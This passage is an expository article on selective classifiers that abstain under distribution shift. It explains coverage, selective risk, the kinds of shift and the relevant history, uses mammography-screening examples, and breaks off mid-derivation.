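# Selective classification when deployment data differ from training data

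## How a selective classifier works, and the ways its data can change

A selective classifier is a classifier that can decline to answer. An ordinary classifier returns one label from a fixed list for every input, such as an X-ray image. A selective classifier adds a rule that decides whether to release each label or abstain, and when it abstains, the case usually goes to a person. Researchers have studied the idea since the 1950s, often under the name "reject option". It suits work in which a wrong answer does far more harm than a delayed one.

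Breast-cancer screening is an everyday case. In the German programme two radiologists read every mammogram, and most of the images show nothing. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used past records to simulate a division of labour: software decides the scans on which it is confident and refers the rest to the radiologist. On its own the software was worse than a single radiologist. At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, it caught 84.6% of the cancers against the radiologist's 87.2%. With referral, the same software and the radiologist together caught 89.8% and raised fewer false alarms. (Vara, the company that makes the software, paid for the study, and the simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident output.)

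*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the company's product in real use at 12 sites. The software tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal, flagged 1.5% as highly suspicious, and made no prediction on the remaining 42% or so. Radiologists still read every scan, so the tags only guided their attention. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal and 30 seconds for scans on which the software abstained.

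### Score, threshold, coverage and risk

Besides the classifier $f$, the system needs a confidence score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\gamma$. The score ranks inputs by how likely the classifier is to get them right. The classifier answers when $s(x) \geq \gamma$ and abstains otherwise; $g(x) = 1$ denotes an answer and $g(x) = 0$ an abstention. The system that Leibig and colleagues simulated has two thresholds on a scale from 0 (unsuspicious) to 1 (malignant) and abstains when the score falls between them, but one threshold is enough to explain the principle.

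A common score for neural networks is the maximum softmax response. The network computes a raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the final values add up to 1. The score is the largest of these values.

Two quantities describe how well the system does. Coverage is the fraction of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write them as

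$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}_P[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}_P[g(X)]}.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of inputs $X$ and their correct labels $Y$, $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over $P$, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because of the division, answering less often lowers the selective risk only if the number of errors falls by a larger proportion than the number of answers.

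Both quantities can be calculated from a finite sample by counting. If we treat the "normal" tags in the German study as the software's answers, coverage was 56.7%, or 262,055 examinations. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of these, a selective risk of about 1.7 in 10,000, compared with a cancer rate of 62 in 10,000 among all the screened women. The true selective risk is probably somewhat higher, because the count omits cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

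### A risk-coverage curve from ten predictions

Suppose a classifier has labelled ten scans and a laboratory has since established the correct labels. The rows below list the scans by confidence score, highest first. Each row shows the result if the threshold equals that row's score, so that the classifier answers that scan and every scan above it.

| Rank | Score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
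|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 3 | 0.94 | right | 30% | 0/3 = 0% |
| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 5 | 0.86 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 = 29% |
| 8 | 0.68 | right | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong | 90% | 3/9 = 33% |
| 10 | 0.55 | right | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

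Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. At full coverage, the risk is 30%, the classifier's ordinary error rate. Risk doesn't always rise with coverage. Here it is higher at 40% coverage than at 60% because of the confident mistake at rank 4. A clinic that wants as many answers as possible, with at most 20% of them wrong, would set the threshold at 0.81. Four scans would then go to the doctor, although the classifier had two of them right.

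Ten scans are far too few for this. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, one error in six answers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as 58%. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed their SGR procedure to account for this kind of chance variation.

To compare whole curves, researchers often use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compute it by joining neighbouring points with straight lines, which gives 0.164 for the ten scans. A score unrelated to correctness would give an average AURC of about 0.30. Ranking all seven right answers above the three wrong ones would give 0.050. The area cannot reach zero because the three errors are still included at full coverage. AURC therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well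 the score ranks its answers. Jaeger and colleagues want one number to reflect both, because some methods of producing a score also change the classifier and therefore its errors.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, instead measure the distance from the perfect ordering at each level of coverage. At 60% coverage a perfect ordering of the ten scans contains no errors, so the distance is 17 percentage points. Not all of that is the fault of the score. Some images are ambiguous, and no score could tell in advance which of them the classifier will happen to get right. Rabanser and Papernot therefore separate out a ranking error. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that the classifier is right on input $x$, let $A_c$ be the inputs that it answers at coverage $c$, and let $A_c^*$ be the equally large set of inputs with the highest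 $\eta$. Then

$$\text{ranking error}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid X \in A_c],$$

which is the accuracy lost purely by answering the wrong inputs.

### Ranking is not calibration

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is a different property. Scores are calibrated if, among predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80% are right. The ten scans' scores average 0.80, but only 70% of the predictions are right, so the scores are overconfident. Squaring every score lowers the average to 0.67, much closer to 70%, but leaves the order and the curve unchanged, and the threshold of 0.81 becomes 0.66. Conversely, a score of 0.70 for all ten scans would match their accuracy exactly but be useless for selection, since any threshold would accept all of them or none.

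Jaeger and colleagues conclude that a threshold requires only scores that rank predictions well. Calibration matters when someone uses the score itself, such as a doctor deciding how much weight to give a prediction. Designers choose the threshold on labelled data called the "calibration set", whether or not the scores are calibrated.

Rescaling the logits beneath a softmax score can reorder inputs, although squaring the score cannot. Suppose a classifier with three classes scores two scans. On scan A, the top logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 5; on scan B, it exceeds both by 1.5. The softmax scores are 0.73 for A and 0.69 for B. Doubling all the logits changes the scores to 0.88 and 0.91, so B now ranks first, although neither predicted label has changed. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, show that rescaling logits can change the whole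 risk-coverage curve. Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method, rescales logits in this way, so it can also alter the ranking slightly.

### Two assumptions about matching data

The discussion so far assumes a single distribution $P$. Examples are usually also assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that, given the distribution, one example carries no information about the next. Two scans of the same woman are not independent, so Leibig and colleagues kept all of each woman's scans on the same side of the split between training and test data. "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same distribution. For a selective classifier, this applies to the training set, the calibration set and the inputs met in deployment.

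People often conflate two assumptions: that training data match deployment data, and that calibration data match deployment data. The first affects how accurate the classifier is and how well its score ranks predictions, while the chosen threshold depends on the second. Liang and colleagues describe a recipe that sets the threshold without using the training data. It takes a finished classifier, computes scores and errors on a small calibration set, picks the threshold that meets a target for coverage or risk, and deploys the classifier with that threshold.

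The same division applies to conformal prediction, a related technique that returns a set of labels built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the guarantee holds for any model, even an incorrect one. *Federated Inference with Reliable Uncertainty Quantification over Wireless Channels via Conformal Prediction* (2023) allows any data set for training but requires calibration and test examples to come from the same distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that a slightly weaker condition is enough. The calibration and test examples need only be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability.

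A classifier trained on Swedish mammograms, with a threshold chosen on German ones, can still meet its error target in Germany, though it will abstain often if it classifies German scans poorly. A classifier trained on German scans may miss that target if its threshold was chosen on an unrepresentative collection. Leibig and colleagues had deliberately gathered extra suspicious cases, so they weighted the validation data behind their thresholds to restore the programme's real mix. For the product in the later study, the developers chose thresholds on separate data "representative of German screening", with rates of 60% for normal tags and 1.5% for alerts. In use, the rates were 56.7% and 1.5%.

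The training set cannot also serve as the calibration set, even if it matches deployment perfectly, because the classifier has already fitted those labels and its scores on them are a poor guide to its errors on new inputs. *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* (2023) explains this in terms of exchangeability, because a new case is exchangeable with held-out data but not with the training data. Geifman and El-Yaniv call their calibration sample a "training set", though in their experiments it consists of held-out images.

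### Four kinds of shift

The training and calibration data come from the source distribution, $P$, and the deployment data come from the target distribution, $Q$. Coverage and selective risk in deployment have the same formulas, with $Q$ in place of $P$. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) sensibly defines selective risk as infinite at zero coverage, so that a system cannot pass a safety test by abstaining on every input.

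Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or appearance, but the correct label for a given input stays the same: $P(x) \neq Q(x)$ but $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists new scanners, new imaging protocols and a different group of patients as common causes in medical imaging. The density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ is an input's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. About 34% of the women in the German study had dense breasts. If the software were used at a clinic where 68% do, and nothing else changed, the ratio would be 2 for scans of dense breasts and about 0.5 for the others. A new scanner may produce images that never occur in the source, and the ratio has no finite value for those images.

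Under class-prior shift, the classes become more or less frequent while the inputs within each class look the same: $P(y) \neq Q(y)$ but $P(x \mid y) = Q(x \mid y)$. For example, cancer might be twice as common in another region, while tumours and healthy tissue look the same. This is not a special case of covariate shift, because the label probabilities for a given input change. Suppose that a faint shadow is 50 times as common in scans with cancer as in scans without. At the German rate of 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, 24% of scans with that shadow show cancer, and at double that rate 39% do. Examples in which only the class frequencies change are hard to find. Among the women whom German radiologists recalled for further tests, 14.9% had cancer, but the healthy women in that group had unusually suspicious scans, so the inputs within a class had changed as well.

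New-class shift occurs when inputs belong to a class that is not among the classifier's labels. For example, if a clerk sends a chest X-ray to the mammography queue, where the only labels are normal, benign and malignant, every label is wrong and the system should abstain. Whether an input counts as new-class shift depends on both the input and the list of labels. A rare lymphoma of the breast is covariate shift for the mammography software, because it is a malignant case that looks unfamiliar, but it is a new class for software that names the type of tumour and has no label for lymphoma. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classifies a new pandemic disease as covariate shift, which makes sense only if an existing label fits the disease.

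Conditional shift, written $P(y \mid x) \neq Q(y \mid x)$, changes the correct label for the same input, or the chance that the model is right about it, in a way that class frequencies alone do not explain. For example, a screening authority might revise its grading rules so that a borderline lesion that counted as benign last year now counts as malignant. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, list different annotation policies and annotators with different levels of experience among the causes, and they see no clear solution without assumptions about how the labelling changed. Conditional shift is also the hardest kind of shift to notice, because the images may look exactly as before.

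The names of these shifts vary from paper to paper, "label shift" most of all. Liang and colleagues use it for new-class shift, while much of the literature uses it for class-prior shift, also called "prior probability shift" and, in medicine, "prevalence shift". *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses "conditional shift" as above, but Castro and colleagues use it for a change in how a disease shows itself in the body, and call changed labels "annotation shift".

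Several kinds of change can also occur together. Castro and colleagues describe a brain-tumour model trained on research scans, mostly of older patients, from a 3-tesla MRI machine, then used in ordinary clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. The clinic scans differ in image quality, the brains differ in size and appearance because the patients differ in age, and the various tumours occur at different frequencies.

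## Why research assumed matching distributions

Since the field began, researchers on selective classification have mostly assumed that training and deployment data come from the same distribution. Each of the founding works uses this assumption for a different purpose, and some of their results depend on it far less than others.

### Chow's rule

The reject option began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated reading a character as a statistical decision and let the machine reject a character when the data were ambiguous. He took the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise as given, so the designer knows $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class for every possible input, before the machine reads anything.

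Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs $d$. Answering with the most probable class then has an expected cost of $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$, and abstaining is cheaper whenever that exceeds $d$. Chow's rule follows:

$$\text{answer if } \max_y P(y \mid x) \geq 1 - d, \text{ otherwise abstain.}$$

No other rule has a lower average cost, because this one takes the cheaper option for every single input.

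With $d = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.7. A scan with an 80% probability of showing cancer gets the answer "malignant", at an expected cost of 0.2. At 60% the expected cost of answering would be 0.4, so the scan goes to the doctor. If the probability of cancer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the scans, the classifier answers 60% of them and gets 15% of those wrong. The average cost per scan is 0.21, against 0.25 for answering everything and 0.30 for answering nothing. (With two classes the larger probability is never below 0.5, so at any $d$ above 0.5 the classifier would never abstain.)

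Chow returned to the problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) and showed that the error rate follows directly from the rejection rate. Raising the abstention cost slightly above some value $t$ lets in only inputs whose error probability is about $t$. Adding up these slices gives all the errors. If $R(t)$ is the fraction of inputs rejected at cost $t$, the fraction of all inputs that the classifier answers wrongly is

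$$E(d) = -\int_0^d t \, dR(t).$$

In the example, $R(t) = 1 - 2t$, so $E(0.3) = 0.09$, which is 15% of the 60% answered. This calculation doesn't require any correct labels.

Chow's rule depends on correct class probabilities, which different kinds of shift affect differently. The rule applies to each input separately, so it does not depend on how often each input occurs. Under covariate shift, a threshold of 0.7 is therefore still optimal for an abstention cost of 0.3, provided that the designer knows $P(y \mid x)$ for the new inputs, although coverage and the error rate may change. Class-prior shift is more damaging because it changes the class probabilities. For a scan with the faint shadow described earlier, the answer "no cancer" has a probability of 76% at the German cancer rate, so the classifier gives that answer. At double that rate, the probability is only 61%, and the classifier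 should abstain. If it still used the old probabilities, it would answer at an expected cost of 0.39 instead of abstaining at a cost of 0.3.

In practice, designers only have estimates of the class probabilities that Chow's rule uses. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) that when these estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. This can happen even when the data have not changed. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images.

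### Any distribution, as long as there is only one

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, did not assume that the probabilities were known. Their learner receives only $m$ labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution $P$, and must produce both a classifier and a rule for abstaining. They model this as a game in which the learner announces a learning algorithm and an adversary then picks the worst $P$ for it. The adversary cannot change $P$ afterwards, so the training examples come from the same distribution that determines coverage and selective risk. Theorists call results of this kind "distribution-free" because they hold for any $P$, but they give no guarantee if $P$ changes after training.

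El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the case without noise, in which some rule in a known list $F$ of candidates labels every input correctly. They showed that if the list is finite, a learner can answer a useful share of inputs and still be guaranteed never to make an error. The learner keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples and answers an input only if all of these candidates agree on it.

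Suppose that a disease is present exactly when a blood marker, measured in whole numbers, reaches some unknown cut-off. The highest healthy patient in the training data has a value of 40 and the lowest sick patient a value of 46. Every cut-off from 41 to 46 fits the data. The candidates all agree that patients at 40 or below are healthy and that those at 46 or above are sick, and they disagree about values from 41 to 45, so there the learner abstains. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the training data, coverage under this strategy is at least

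$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\,O\!\left(|F| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

so the share of abstentions shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other error-free strategy has higher coverage.

Of the two halves of this result, only the coverage guarantee requires new patients to resemble the old ones. The answers are right because the true cut-off is among the candidates, and that holds wherever a patient comes from. If a new clinic sees mostly patients with values from 41 to 45, the learner still makes no errors as long as the cut-off is the same, but it hardly ever answers.

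That robustness comes from the noise-free setting, which few real problems satisfy, and from insisting on zero error. El-Yaniv and Wiener also gave a bound for learners who accept some errors in exchange for more answers. If $\Phi_0$ is the guaranteed coverage of the error-free strategy and $\Phi$ the coverage of the more permissive one, the selective risk is at most

$$\frac{1 - \Phi_0/\Phi}{1 - \Phi_0} \cdot \frac{1}{m}\left(\ln|F| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

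The bound is zero at $\Phi = \Phi_0$ and rises to the ordinary bound at $\Phi = 1$, where the classifier always answers. Above $\Phi_0$, the errors do depend on $P$, because the learner may answer some inputs on which the candidates disagree. Errors on these inputs are rare only because the inputs are rare in the training distribution.

Designers also changed how they specified when a classifier should abstain. Chow assigned a penalty to each abstention. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe two alternatives, which they credit to Pietraszek: fix the largest acceptable error rate and answer as much as possible, or fix the coverage and make as few errors as possible. Both are easier to use, since it is often hard to choose a penalty for abstaining, but they make the threshold depend on the input distribution. With a penalty of 0.3 and correct probabilities, the threshold is 0.7 for any mix of inputs,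 whereas the threshold that yields 2% errors, or 80% coverage, depends on how often each kind of input appears.

### Deep networks and the halved validation set

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this framework to deep networks. They preferred to set a target error rate rather than a penalty for abstaining, because the penalty can be hard to quantify, as when a self-driving car hands control back to the driver. Their SGR procedure picks the threshold so that the selective risk stays below the target with high probability.

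For the main test they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network labelled 93.54% of the validation images correctly. They split the validation images at random into two halves of about 5,000, chose the threshold on one half and measured the result on the other. With a target of 1% errors and a permitted failure probability of 0.001, the classifier answered 78.6% of the second half and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those answers wrong. The measured error stayed below the calculated bound for all six targets they tried. They repeated the test on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

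These results are good evidence that the statistics work and that softmax scores rank photographs well. They could not have exposed a failure of the i.i.d. assumption, because a random split draws both halves from the same distribution. In the paper's opening example, by contrast, a car meets a situation it cannot handle, which probably lies outside the distribution used to calibrate it.

### What the assumption made possible

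Like Chow before them, El-Yaniv and Wiener included matching distributions in the definition of the problem, so readers have to infer the assumption's appeal from what it allows.

Assuming matching distributions lets researchers define which inputs an ideal classifier would answer and measure how far a real one falls short. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) defines an optimum for changed data too. It ranks each input by $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$, where $p_c$ is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w$ the density of those it gets wrong. For a given classifier and mix of inputs, this gives the same order as ranking by the true probability of a correct answer. But both densities depend on the mixture of familiar and changed inputs that the classifier meets, so nobody can compute this optimum from the source data alone.

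When test and deployment data match, a modest sample can also bound the error rate of a system that nobody understands. If a classifier with a fixed threshold makes no error in 300 held-out answers, its true selective risk is below 1% with 95% confidence. The calculation requires no knowledge of the network or the images, only that the 300 answers and future ones arise in the same way. Engineers used this approach long before deep learning. Highleyman's *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) described testing a recognition machine on fresh patterns as a popular way to estimate its error and rejection probabilities from the proportions it misread and rejected. This wording treats both probabilities as properties of the machine, although they depend just as much on the patterns it receives.

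Assuming matching distributions also made methods easy to compare. On a single test set, each method has one risk-coverage curve and one AURC, and the method with the lowest AURC ranks first. If the data can change, each method has a different curve for each change, and a confidence score that does best on blurred photographs may do worst on drawings. Ranking the methods then requires deciding which changes matter, which depends on the application.

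Researchers also assumed matching distributions because theory can guarantee little if the data may change in any way. For any input that a classifier answers, a possible target distribution contains only that input with a different correct label, and the selective risk on that distribution is 100%. Only a classifier that never answers is safe against every such distribution. Even if the labels cannot change, a classifier may be of no use on the new data. In the blood-marker example, a clinic whose patients all fall between 41 and 45 would get no answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener found that this can happen without any shift, since for linear classifiers some distributions force any learner that insists on zero error to abstain on the entire input space. A useful guarantee therefore needs some limit on how the data can change, and the simplest limit is to assume that they don't change.

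### Other fields took the changed data

Researchers did study deployment data that differ from training data, but most of them were not working on selective classification. Liang and colleagues describe roughly this division of labour.

| Field | Task | Change it mostly studies |
|---|---|---|
| Selective classification | abstain on likely errors | none |
| Out-of-distribution detection | flag inputs from outside the source distribution | new classes |
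| Open-set recognition | classify known classes and flag the rest | new classes |
| Robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation | classify changed inputs correctly, without abstaining | covariate shift |

The division is convenient, but combining the parts doesn't produce a safe classifier. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 scans to its software. The usual scanner produced 900 of them, and the software gets 45 wrong. A new scanner produced the other 100, and the software gets 20 wrong. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would remove all 100 scans from the new scanner, including 80 correct predictions, and leave the 45 errors among the rest. Coverage would be 90% and selective risk 5%. A perfect selective classifier with the same coverage would remove all 65 errors, plus 35 correct predictions, and make no mistakes. Liang and colleagues make this argument in general form, and it seems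 right whenever the aim is reliable answers. A detector is still useful for other purposes, such as alerting the hospital to a new scanner.

The fields also kept separate tests, a practice that Jaeger and colleagues criticise. According to Liang and colleagues, even researchers who combined a confidence score with a novelty score evaluated ordinary errors and new classes as two tasks. A method could therefore do well on both tasks without anyone measuring the error rate among the answers it would release.

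### How far "mostly" holds

Liang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, despite decades of research, most methods still addressed only the case in which deployment data match training data. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Heng and Soh likewise say that most evaluations are i.i.d., and that the few studies of shift concentrate on new classes and neglect covariate shift. Both claims are impressions rather than counts, and they come from introductions that motivate the papers' own methods. Heng and Soh's claim is also slightly too broad, since Liang and colleagues had already tested covariate shift, and Heng and Soh use Liang and colleagues' score as a baseline. Still, the claims fit the founding works, and El-Yaniv and Wiener had already remarked in 2010 that most rejection mechanisms were based on ambiguity or lack of confidence.

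The clearest exception to the assumption of matching distributions is novelty rejection, in which a model rejects inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, which is for inputs on which the model cannot determine the right answer. The survey traces novelty rejection, which pattern-recognition engineers called "distance rejection", back to work by Dubuisson and others in 1985. It lists drift among the causes, alongside broken sensors and inputs built to deceive the model.

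Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, show why Chow's rule needed an additional density test. A car's computer had to recognise a worn-out catalytic converter from sensor readings. The engineers had readings from only one fresh converter and one aged one, because ageing more on a test bench was too expensive. Converters in use would be somewhere between these two states most of the time, and a few would end up more worn than the aged one. Chow's rule cannot detect such unknown states because it divides all the probability among the known classes. Boatas and colleagues kept the rule, with an abstention cost of 0.3, but also rejected any reading where the estimated density of the training data, $f(x)$, fell below 0.02.

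Chow's rule and distance rejection can abstain on different inputs. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed readings centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. At a reading of 2, each class has a probability of 50%, so Chow's rule abstains, but the density of 0.054 is high enough to pass the distance test. At a reading of 10, the second class has a probability of almost exactly 100%, so Chow's rule would answer, but distance rejection abstains because the density is only about 0.000000003.

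Boatas and colleagues went further and marked out regions where a rejected reading probably meant "unknown but still good" or "worse than the aged converter". They had not yet measured the false-alarm rates and said road and endurance tests were still to come, so the paper describes a design for changed data but gives no evidence of how well it performed.

Researchers in chemistry use statistical models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, but their data cover only a tiny part of the possible molecules. In *Assessment of Machine Learning Reliability Methods for Quantifying the Applicability Domain*, Toplak, Mocnik and colleagues (2014) explain that one of the OECD's five quality criteria for such models concerns the "applicability domain", the range of molecules for which predictions are reliable enough. They compare it to the reject option and note that machine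 learning had no well-established equivalent.

Their own test is only a partial exception, however. Toplak and colleagues compared ten reliability scores on 20 data sets, using models that predict a quantity instead of a class. On ten smaller data sets they also checked whether predictions inside an estimated domain were more accurate, and in eight they were. In one of those eight, the average error fell from 0.95 to 0.46, although only 3% of the molecules lay inside the domain. Scores based on distance from the training data, the usual approach in the field, generally ranked worst. But the comparison used cross-validation, which splits a single collection into training and test parts, so all the molecules came from the same source. That may have put distance scores at a disadvantage, since they are meant for molecules from elsewhere.

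In *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees* (2019), Feng and colleagues tested abstaining models on a real change of patient population. They used records from a database of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients to predict deaths in hospital and length of stay. They trained the models only on patients under forty, then tested them on patients both under and over forty. Their method scored better than the alternatives in both age groups. For the confidence intervals on the models' coverage, however, they trained on all age groups, so they checked the statistical guarantee on data that matched the training data.

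Recent work still distinguishes ambiguity from novelty, but the methods often make little use of the distinction. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines both kinds of rejection but uses the largest class probability as its score, as Chow's rule does. That probability can be close to 1 for an input far from all the training data, as with the reading of 10.

Given these precedents, Liang and colleagues overstate the novelty of their framework, which covers familiar inputs, covariate shift and new classes together. They call it the first of its kind in the selective-classification literature and write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had explicitly considered rejecting the errors that covariate shift causes. But Feng and colleagues had tested abstaining models on an unfamiliar age group, Kamath and colleagues had studied in 2020 when question-answering systems should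 abstain on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions, and researchers on malware filters had built classifiers that abstain as malicious software changes. Dubuisson's school had combined Chow's rule with distance rejection decades earlier. Liang and colleagues do appear to be the first to take finished deep networks, test them on all three kinds of input together, and judge confidence scores by the errors that remained among the answers.

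## How a changed mix of inputs alters error rate and coverage

Three numbers determine coverage and selective risk: the share of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly, the share of its correct labels that it releases, and the share of its wrong labels that it releases. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 source scans, 900 of them correctly, and its threshold releases 784 of the correct labels and 16 of the wrong ones. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. The table shows how different changes in the data could affect both if the threshold stays the same.

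| Change | Right labels released | Wrong labels released | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source data) | 784 of 900 | 16 of 100 | 80% | 2.0% |
| More errors | 697 of 800 | 32 of 200 | 73% | 4.4% |
| Worse ranking | 760 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 80% | 5.0% |
| All scores higher | 886 of 900 | 64 of 100 | 95% | 6.7% |
| All scores lower | 496 of 900 | 4 of 100 | 50% | 0.8% |

If the classifier makes more errors but its score still separates right from wrong answers as well as before, a higher threshold would bring the risk back down but reduce coverage. If the score ranks the scans less accurately, no threshold gives 2% risk at 80% coverage, and the clinic sees nothing unusual because the classifier abstains as often as before. If all the scores rise or fall by the same amount, the scans stay in the same order, and moving the threshold by that amount restores the original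 risk and coverage. Until someone moves it, the clinic gets 64 errors instead of 16 if the scores rose, or 500 scans to read instead of 200 if they fell.

Real changes usually combine these effects. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold for the language model Qwen3-4B on school science questions, aiming for at most 10% errors. With the original prompt, coverage was 86.9% and selective risk 7.3%. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, coverage at the same threshold fell to 67.4% and risk rose to 20.3%. They attribute this to the threshold, because the new prompt made the model less confident even in its right answers. But the model's accuracy or its ranking must also have got worse, since lower confidence alone would have made the classifier more selective.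 A new threshold, chosen with the reasoning prompt, lowered risk to 6.7% and coverage to 36%.

### Mixing familiar and changed inputs

Deployment rarely replaces all the inputs at once. More often a fraction $\pi$ of the traffic has changed and the rest still comes from the source distribution. Let $c_0$ and $r_0$ be the coverage and selective risk on familiar inputs, and $c_1$ and $r_1$ the same quantities on changed ones. Adding up the answers, and then the errors among them, gives

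$$\text{coverage} = (1-\pi)c_0 + \pi c_1, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{(1-\pi)c_0 r_0 + \pi c_1 r_1}{(1-\pi)c_0 + \pi c_1}.$$

The classifier above has 80% coverage and 2% selective risk on source data. Suppose that 30% of its inputs have changed, and that it answers 60% of the changed inputs and gets 20% of those answers wrong. Of every 1,000 inputs, the 700 unchanged ones produce 560 answers and about 11 errors, and the 300 changed ones produce 180 answers and 36 errors. Overall coverage falls from 80% to 74%, and selective risk rises from 2% to 6.4%. The changed inputs cause about three quarters of the errors, even though the classifier abstains on them more often.

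If the changed 30% of inputs belong to classes absent from the training data, every answer to them is wrong. If the classifier answers only 30% of these inputs, it still makes 90 additional errors per 1,000 total inputs. Coverage is then 0.65 and selective risk is 15.6%. To keep the risk at 5%, the classifier would have to abstain on 94% of the new-class inputs.

At the same 30% acceptance rate, the risk doubles from 2% to 4% when new-class inputs make up only 5.3% of traffic, while coverage falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. If the classifier were as confident on new classes as on familiar ones and answered 80% of them, a 30% share of new-class inputs would leave coverage at 0.80, but 31% of the answers would be wrong. Coverage is easy to monitor because it doesn't require correct labels, but steady coverage is not evidence that the risk is steady.

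Liang and colleagues also treat all deployment inputs as a single distribution. They assume that earlier processing has removed outliers that follow no statistical pattern, because coverage and risk would not be well defined otherwise. The formula has a similar limitation. If $\pi$ is 5% on weekdays and 40% at weekends, the system has a different selective risk in each period, and the average of the two is not accurate for either.

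### What the density ratio can and cannot bound

Under covariate shift, the density ratio $w(x)$ turns averages over the target into averages over the source. An input that is three times as common in the target simply counts three times:

$$\text{coverage}_Q = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk}_Q = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,g(X)]}.$$

These formulas are also the basis for reweighting calibration data, a repair that requires an estimate of $w$. Even without an estimate, an upper limit on the ratio gives a simple bound. If no input is more than $B$ times as common in the target as in the source, then

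$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell g] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell g] \leq B\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell g].$$

In the running example, released errors make up 0.80 × 2% = 1.6% of source traffic. With $B = 5$, they can make up at most 8% of target traffic.

That is a share of all inputs, however, and selective risk is a share of the answers. At an unchanged coverage of 80%, 8% of traffic means a selective risk of 10%. But coverage can also fall, because the 20% of inputs on which the classifier abstains may become up to five times as common too. In the worst case allowed by $B = 5$, released errors make up 8% of the target, the classifier abstains on the other 92%, and every answer it gives is wrong. As long as $B(1-c) < 1$, where $c$ and $r$ are the source coverage and risk, the worst possible selective risk is

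$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{B\,c\,r}{1 - B(1-c)}\right\},$$

which is 5.3% for $B = 2$, 12% for $B = 3$ and 32% for $B = 4$. For images that never occur in the source, no finite $B$ exists and the bound says nothing.

The worst case is pessimistic, since it requires the shift to favour exactly the inputs that the classifier wrongly answers. At the other extreme, if every answered input has the same 2% chance of error, the risk stays at 2% under any covariate shift. Writing $e(x)$ for the chance of error on input $x$, the exact change is

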